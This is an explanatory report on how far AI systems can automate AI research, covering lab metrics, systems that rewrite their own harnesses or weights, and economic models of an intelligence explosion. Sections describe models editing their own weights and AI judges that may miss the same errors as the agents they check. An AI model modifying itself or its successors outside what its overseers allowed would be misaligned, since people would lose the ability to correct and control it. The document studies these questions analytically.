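The larger AlphaGo Zero network needs about 34 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position. With 1,600 evaluations per move, 200 moves per game and 29 million games, the total is about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. For GPT-3, the usual formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion training tokens, which is also about 3.2 × 10²³. The estimates are too rough to show which system used more compute, but similar amounts produced very different ranges of ability.

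The comparison shows that compute alone doesn't create breadth. It is less conclusive about human data, because AlphaGo Zero's world contained only Go, so no agent could have learned French there by any method. A fairer test would put an agent that had never seen human text into a world as varied as the one that text describes, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Programmers would have to build a simulated world that varied. The internet is already varied enough, but an agent there would again be learning from human text.

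Human text is, for now, the easiest known source of breadth, and the evidence on coverage explains why RL works so much better when it starts there. Training could still be decoupled from new human input, because the existing text can serve as the starting point. If RL can keep turning problems that a model rarely solves into ones it solves reliably, each round can bring harder problems within reach without new human text. The results from self-play and prolonged RL suggest that this can continue for a while in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably. However much compute developers have, they will need new information from outside the model to keep up with changes in the world and in people's preferences.

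## How much AI research can AI systems do themselves?

Human researchers designed every training method described so far. They invented GRPO, chose the rewards, and noticed when a proposer had started writing useless questions. This work is part of the research loop, and people must keep doing it because each new model brings new problems. A developer that automated the whole training loop would still need people to improve the method, unless AI systems could do that too.

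AI research involves choosing questions, forming ideas, writing code, running experiments, judging the results, and deciding what to train next. AI agents at the leading laboratories now write most of the code and run many of the experiments. There is much less evidence that they can do the rest, and most of that evidence comes from companies that sell the agents.

### Writing code and running experiments

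By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Engineers still direct and review the work.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster. Like Go, this task has an exact score, and failed attempts do little harm.

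On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. But Anthropic uses another copy of Claude to decide which sessions succeeded, and that copy may miss the same mistakes as the first.

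OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give more of OpenAI's breakdown by type of work:

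| Type of work | Estimated success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved, so the trend may not be due to the models alone. The low rate for building environments matters because people still build most of the environments used in self-play.

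A 46 percent success rate is useful when a researcher checks the results, but it is too low for a long project without such checks. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and one unnoticed failure ruins it. Agents would complete it correctly about once in 2,400 attempts, since 0.46¹⁰ is about 0.0004. If a check caught every failure and agents could make up to five attempts at each task, each task would succeed with probability 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95 percent, and the whole project would succeed about 62 percent of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But it shows how much automated research depends on judging results reliably.

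### Judging results, forming ideas and choosing questions

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Der Spiegel (2026) says that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. Anthropic has automated part of this checking with a Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is enough to be valuable alongside human review but too few to replace it.

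Anthropic also tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and showed models only the work up to that point. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision could be improved on, so the result doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments.

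Language models have contributed some ideas for training methods. Sakana AI, a Tokyo laboratory, reported in 2024 that a language model had invented DiscoPOP, an algorithm for learning from preferences, through repeated rounds of proposals and tests. For the largest models, though, most of the important ideas still seem to come from people. OpenAI asked its researchers who came up with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of its most advanced models. According to the same Russian report, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Pretraining researchers had worked out some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas. Another was confident of knowing better than the agents which ideas deserved attention, but not at all confident that this would last.

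People also choose the questions. Anthropic says that, for now, people are better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. A researcher told Der Spiegel that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve. Anthropic argues that relying on people for these decisions may limit automation less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it.

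Deciding what to train requires all of this judgement, and a poorly chosen large run can occupy a cluster for weeks. OpenAI's 35 percent success rate for launching training runs doesn't measure that judgement, because an agent can correctly launch a run that wasn't worth doing.

### What the laboratories' headline figures measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task when it completes most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The estimated share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

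This is a more demanding measure than the share of merged code. An engineer who tells Claude what to write, function by function, raises Claude's share of the code without raising the share of work that Claude leads. The index still doesn't measure independence, because a person writes the prompt and supervises the result.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had developed an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

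Another measure is how much agent work each person directs. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the top tenth used about $23,000 or more. If researchers can keep directing more agents without lowering the quality of the work, research will need less human time per unit of compute. But the measure also counts hours agents spend on failed tasks, so it could rise without any increase in useful research.

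Both companies choose these definitions and report the results themselves, and they benefit when customers and investors believe their agents are capable. A paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no systematic reporting across the industry on how much research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI's interviews, published the following month, partly address the last of these for one company. Whether automation has made AI progress faster is a separate question.

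### Systems that search for better programs and training methods

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses a language model to modify programs. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system then modifies the best ones further. It found a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices. DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important part of the software for training Gemini by 23 percent, which reduced Gemini's total training time by about 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a very small example of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors.

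The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with the University of British Columbia, modifies its own code. It consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model instructions and tools. The system keeps an archive of agents and, as *Dalek* (2026) explains, selects parents based on their performance and number of existing descendants. Each parent rewrites its own harness while the language model's weights stay fixed, and the system tests the new agent on coding problems. The system's score on SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues from which SWE-bench Verified comes, more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points. Newer language models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, so conventional development eventually produced larger gains than this search did.

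In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Amazon that automates post-training, the training stages after pretraining. They entered it in a public contest to improve a 30-billion-parameter model's performance on logic puzzles. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the training data or method, and an eighth reran the baseline to measure random variation. The agents launched training runs, debugged failures and evaluated the results. Another agent then used their findings to rewrite the search instructions for the next round.

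| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score placed it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the leader's 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score, mainly by improving on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The system then revised its instructions to favour changes that might lower the internal score but would raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about how to do the research rather than ordinary optimisation.

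They are right that it was a good decision, but people had written the fixed rules that encouraged it. Those rules, which the system could not edit, made the leaderboard authoritative and treated a gap between the two scores as a warning. The system also used the leaderboard to guide its search, so the 0.86 isn't an independent test of the final model. But human entrants could do the same, so the comparison with them may still be fair.

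Every round started from the same base model and human-written code, and only the search instructions carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on one another's intermediate results, but this didn't work, partly because unintended variations accumulated along with the improvements. Restarting avoided this problem, but it also prevented any round from further training an earlier round's model.

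*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes another system that automates post-training, for models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. It outperformed the other automated systems on all four models tested. On code generation, its version of the smallest model scored close to the 68.9 percent achieved by the official instruction-tuned version. So agents can now nearly match human post-training on some measures, at least for small models.

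### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents worked on an open question in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score compared the strong model's performance under weak supervision with a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

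The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a score of 70 percent would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents worked about ten times as many hours. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings as they went, so later experiments could build on earlier ones.

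This is some of the strongest evidence that agents can form and test their own ideas. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents a clear number to improve. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Models that change weights

SEAL, introduced by Adam Zweiger and colleagues in 2025, has a language model write its own training data and then train on it. The model reads a passage and writes notes about it, and reinforcement learning favours the notes that most improve the model's later answers. The model's accuracy on questions answered without seeing the passage was 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone and 47.0 percent after training with SEAL. Its notes became more useful over two rounds of reinforcement learning. But when the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

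In November 2026, two groups had models edit weights directly, without training. The first, at MIT, had GPT-6 Astra edit a much smaller model. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), changing 0.016 percent of the small model's weights raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Astra had fixed the model's tendency to repeat the same text endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely had this problem, so the method seems better at repairing faults than at adding knowledge.

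In the second experiment, Fan, He and colleagues (2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model edit itself. They gave it its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python workspace that blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

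In one session, the model compared its internal states on answers it had finished with those on answers that had run out of tokens. The difference between the two averages gave a direction u, scaled to length 1. The model then changed two matrices in its eighth layer as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This reduces each matrix W's contribution in that direction by 5 percent. The edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

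Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three. Those edits improved on the original model by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, though the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant. The largest gain came from adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. After this change, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer.

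The improvements over the eight sessions were not cumulative, although the preprint's statement that accuracy "only rises" makes them sound so. Each session started from the original weights, and its edit replaced the previous one. If the three successful sessions were independent and their gains differed, the gains would come in increasing order by chance one time in six. The experiment shows that the model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not that an edited model is better at finding the next one.

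In a further test, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with strong random noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, raising the copy's accuracy to 33 percent. It also made unnecessary changes to 19 other matrices, without which accuracy would have been 55 percent. Smaller models in the same family made no edits or did nothing useful in either task. The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the work by 26 November.

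### Do the improvements accumulate?

For research to improve itself over many rounds, something useful has to carry over from each round to the next. These systems differ a lot in this respect:

| System | What people set up | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and an automatic evaluator | The best programs so far |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model, the first agent and the coding tests | An archive of rewritten agents |
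| A-Evolve-Training | The base model, working training code and fixed search rules | Search instructions, including a list of dead ends |
| Automated alignment researchers | The problem and the scoring rubric | Findings shared between agents |
| SEAL | The passages, the questions and the training procedure | Better note-writing, but with forgetting of earlier passages |
| Illinois weight editing | The practice problems, the tools and the final check | No edited weights |

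A system that carries something over has not necessarily become better at making improvements. To test this for an agent that has rewritten itself for ten rounds, researchers could give the original and latest versions the same program to improve and the same amount of compute. If the latest version produced the better program, it would have become a better improver. A higher benchmark score alone isn't enough evidence, because ten rounds of search could raise the score even if the agent never got better at searching.

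Researchers rarely run this test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent evaluated the final system on tasks that played no part in selecting changes. Only 22 percent checked the results of at least two reruns of the full process, so many of the reported gains could come from a lucky run. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

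Some evidence also suggests that simpler methods do as well. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2026) of automatic harness improvement and simple test-time scaling, which spends extra computation on each problem. Both methods had the same feedback and computing budget. Improving the harness didn't consistently do better, and its gains carried over only partly to new tasks. *Dalek* also describes STOP, a 2024 system that repeatedly improved its own improvement program. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Similarly, only the largest model in the Illinois experiment could improve itself. Stronger models may therefore accumulate gains in settings where today's models don't, though neither experiment establishes this.

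### Open-ended research

In almost all these successes, a program could score the results. Much research can't be scored this way, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

Reproducing known results is much easier to score. In 2025, Bingchen Zhao and colleagues asked agents to reproduce known ways to speed up the training of a small language model. Shi and colleagues note that the agents struggled even with detailed hints. Agents have improved greatly since then, and this kind of task now looks like one of their strengths. Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in a benchmark called CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. However, reproducing a paper doesn't involve choosing the research question, where people still seem to have their clearest advantage.

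### A five-level scale

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for progress towards "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors. According to Live Science, people still lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and they eventually improve the way they improve themselves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same scale to Duan and colleagues, and describes it as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process.

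*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Duan et al., 2026) also distinguishes structural from effective recursion. Recursion is structural if a change made in one round controls a later round. It is effective if the change also leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. By these definitions, A-Evolve-Training is structurally recursive, because each round's findings changed the instructions for the next. Shi and colleagues haven't shown that it is effectively recursive, since they ran only one campaign and did not compare the revised instructions with the originals on equal terms. The Illinois sessions were not even structurally recursive with respect to model weights, because each began with the original model.

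RAND assessed in October that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Laboratories may have systems they haven't described publicly. OpenAI's November figures show agents doing more of the work, while people still supply most of the main ideas. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the scale describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

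## Would AI progress accelerate without human labour?

If AI systems could do all the research themselves, progress could continue without people and might also speed up. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this acceleration in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

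Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion may not follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better machines could still arrive more and more slowly. The team therefore asks when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This differs from recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Such a system could still improve ever more slowly.

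### Removing a bottleneck once

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of research by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, research would be only five times faster, because the remaining 20 percent would take as long as before.

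Automating the last 20 percent removes the cap. If all of the work then went ten times faster, a developer could make ten years of progress in one. The pace would stay at that level unless the AI systems that came out of the faster research sped up research again.

Forethought roughly estimates how much AI progress would initially speed up when a company could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because the AI systems and researchers complement each other, together they might supply ten times as much thinking as the researchers alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and compute for the rest, software would improve about √10, or 3.2, times faster. AI progress overall would be about twice as fast, because it also depends on growth in compute, which would not speed up.

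### The standard growth model

To find out whether the pace would keep rising, economists adapt a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little compute it takes to reach a given ability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Let E be research effort. The growth rate of A is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

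where k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same machines. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as developers can hire. If AI systems do all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient allows the same chips to run about twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

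$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, because the growth rate then rises with A. Growth is steady if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7, so r is about 1.43. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 19 percent less time. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.9 months and the tenth takes less than one. If λ is 0.5 instead, with β unchanged, r is 0.71 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so the tenth takes 21 months. Both cases assume research without human labour, but progress speeds up only in the first.

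The first case can't be literally true, because the doubling times add up to about 32 months however many doublings there are, so software would become infinitely good within three years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop, from one generation of AI to the next, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and it could leave people little time to adapt. Suppose each generation takes a month, and successive generations multiply A by 2, 3, 4 and so on. After ten months A has grown about 40-million-fold, whereas ten ordinary doublings would multiply it by 1,024.

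### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the growing difficulty must have offset the growth in effort, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham's team assumes that software efficiency and effort, which includes both staff and compute for experiments, have each tripled every year. This gives an r of 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

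Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that other estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Their main weakness is the growth rate of software, which nobody can observe directly. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and most estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training. In the studies Ho collected, estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

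Ho guesses that the improvement is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. If research effort triples each year, a tenfold improvement implies an r of ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. A 2-fold improvement would imply an r of 0.63, and a 50-fold improvement an r of 3.6. Ho's uncertainty about this single input therefore covers both a feedback loop that fades and one that accelerates explosively.

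The method also assumes that r will stay the same when AI systems take over the research. It could change because AI systems may be good at a different mix of tasks from people, and easy ideas may run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, so it can be improved at most twofold. If AI systems mainly improve parts like this, growth could speed up only until the other parts limit further progress, which would be another case of Amdahl's law, applied to the software itself.

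Experiments would provide better evidence. Developers could give some research teams more people and others more compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that

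$$E = \sqrt{\text{thinking} \times \text{experimental compute}}$$

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the amount of thinking raises effort by only 41 percent. This has the same effect as halving λ, which in the earlier example made progress slow down instead of explode.

Developers use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other unreleased work. This shows that experiments are valuable, but not how well a developer could manage with fewer experiments and more thought. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure that from changes in the prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

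Better software also allows more experiments on the same chips. If training a test model takes half the compute, twice as many tests can be run. AI researchers might also learn more from each test. These gains depend on results from small experiments holding for large models, and often they don't. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale.

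There is some direct evidence on what happens when a developer buys more AI labour. Cunningham and others at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. They estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that E may rise much less than the number of AI researchers, though the experiment covered only one task and the agents' curve came from a single run.

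### Advances that work only at larger scale

The model also assumes that a software advance is equally useful at any size of training run. Ho explains why this may be badly wrong. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In one set of experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to do as well in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued up to 10²³ operations, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as an LSTM.

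So a single invention can look like years of steady software progress because developers keep training larger models with it. In this study, most of the gain between the LSTM and modern Transformers came from the new design and a better balance between model size and data. Research effort would then explain much less of the historical growth rate of A than the estimates of r assume. Forethought considers it possible that software would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which Forethought accepts could prevent an explosion.

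Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capabilities C, where T is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves C unchanged, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm.

The evidence for scale dependence is thin. The experiments didn't test improvements in data or post-training, and they stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Past advances might favour large scale even if other kinds are possible, because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would benefit from it. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that do more with small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

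Ho thinks scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15 percent chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. That seems reasonable, since the bottleneck would be severe if real, but the evidence for it comes largely from one study.

### Hardware

By definition, the stock of hardware hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. In practice hardware does grow, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year. This growth would matter less as software progress sped up. If AI systems compressed a year of software progress into a month, computing capacity would grow by only about 10 percent in that month.

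AI could also create a feedback loop through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats software as one of several parts of AI development where such a loop could arise. For instance, better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but they could keep progress accelerating even if r is somewhat below 1. Shortages of power and capital could hold these larger loops back, as could political resistance. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

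### Forethought's argument about data

Computation can replace some human text and tasks, but it does so unevenly, as earlier sections showed. In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop AI progress from accelerating.

The essay first dismisses the quantity of data as an obstacle. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, which let models reach the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also train many test models on the same data, so they don't need new data for every experiment.

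Data quality is a more serious problem. Forethought concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may be due to better data, and that most of this improvement came from bringing data closer to the human-quality ceiling described earlier. Above that ceiling, an AI system would have to use scarce compute to think for a long time before it could write demonstrations better than any it had seen, so Forethought expects each improvement to take more compute.

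The essay's most original point is that AI systems might understand the methods they invent less deeply than the methods they replace. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, forum posts and working programs, but a new method has none of these. Forethought calls the resulting handicap a paradigm tax. Because of it, an AI system that matches human researchers on familiar methods might fall behind them again after inventing something better.

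Forethought argues that if the AI wrote a paper about the invention, training the next model on that one paper would not be enough, because current language models learn from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever takes in. The AI would have to generate many varied examples, using the methods described earlier for synthetic data, or find a way to learn from fewer, and either would take time. Forethought adds that AI would eventually be better than people at learning new methods, since thousands of copies could practise at once.

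These problems would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they don't slow later steps more than earlier ones. Suppose that without them AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50 percent longer, the times become six months and one and a half, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Once an AI surpasses the quality of human data, it has no human data to draw on for any further improvement, so the handicap applies to both steps. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

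Forethought is more doubtful about the period before an explosion. It argues that automating AI research may itself require data on most parts of the job, because RL training on one kind of task still transfers only weakly to others. It treats learning to do every other job as a separate problem, for which it expects AI researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

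That step relies on an analogy with AlphaZero. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games, so an algorithm developed in a data centre might learn nursing or contract law. This is encouraging, but AlphaZero had perfect rules and scoring in each game. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a less favourable outcome, in which AI progress accelerates in coding, mathematics and AI's own optimisation while its other abilities improve much more slowly.

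### What if the delay grows at each step?

Forethought's arithmetic is correct if the delay is the same percentage of each step. Forethought gives reasons to expect this but no measurements, and other kinds of delay would have different effects. The table adds three kinds of delay to the earlier example, in which the first doubling of software takes six months and each later one takes 19 percent less time than the one before.

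| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Every doubling takes one extra month | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| The handicap grows by 30% each time | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 16.9 |

A fixed delay of one month allows progress to accelerate at first, but each doubling still takes at least a month, so growth settles into a steady exponential. Such a delay could occur if AI systems had to wait for a large training run or a real-world trial at every step. Software that doubled every month would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year, which is extremely fast by today's standards.

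If the handicap itself grows, acceleration in this example continues only while that growth stays below 23 percent per doubling.

The handicap could plausibly grow. The first method an AI system invents would build on ideas that people have written about extensively. The next method might build on the first, so the AI would have no human explanation of either one. Checking could also get harder, as it did for R-Zero, which generated more and more invalid questions over repeated rounds.

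The handicap could also shrink. An AI system that worked out how to teach its successor one new method might reuse the procedure for the next, and Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear once learning becomes efficient enough. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that a real explosion might be impossible until AI learns from examples about as efficiently as people do. Nobody has measured the delay across even two such steps, so a constant delay is only a reasonable starting assumption.

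### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare the condition for acceleration with data from AI companies. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times \big(\text{research effort gained per ECI point}\big) \times \big(\text{ECI points gained per unit of } \ln A\big) > 1$$

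They set r to 1, as above, and estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 from the relationship between compute and ECI scores. A one-point ECI improvement must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the loop to sustain itself. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The team estimates the actual gain from the period since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. The team considers the engineers' figure too high, so the true value is probably lower still. It concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was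 getting stronger.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. If progress depends on growing compute and r is only 0.5, the threshold rises to 31 percent. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper is most useful for identifying what developers would have to measure, especially how much research effort each improvement in AI adds.

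Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month. He accepts that AI already helps with AI research and expects it to become superhuman wherever a program can check the answers, but he doubts that this would lead to a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calculation by Cunningham's team implies a factor of less than two.

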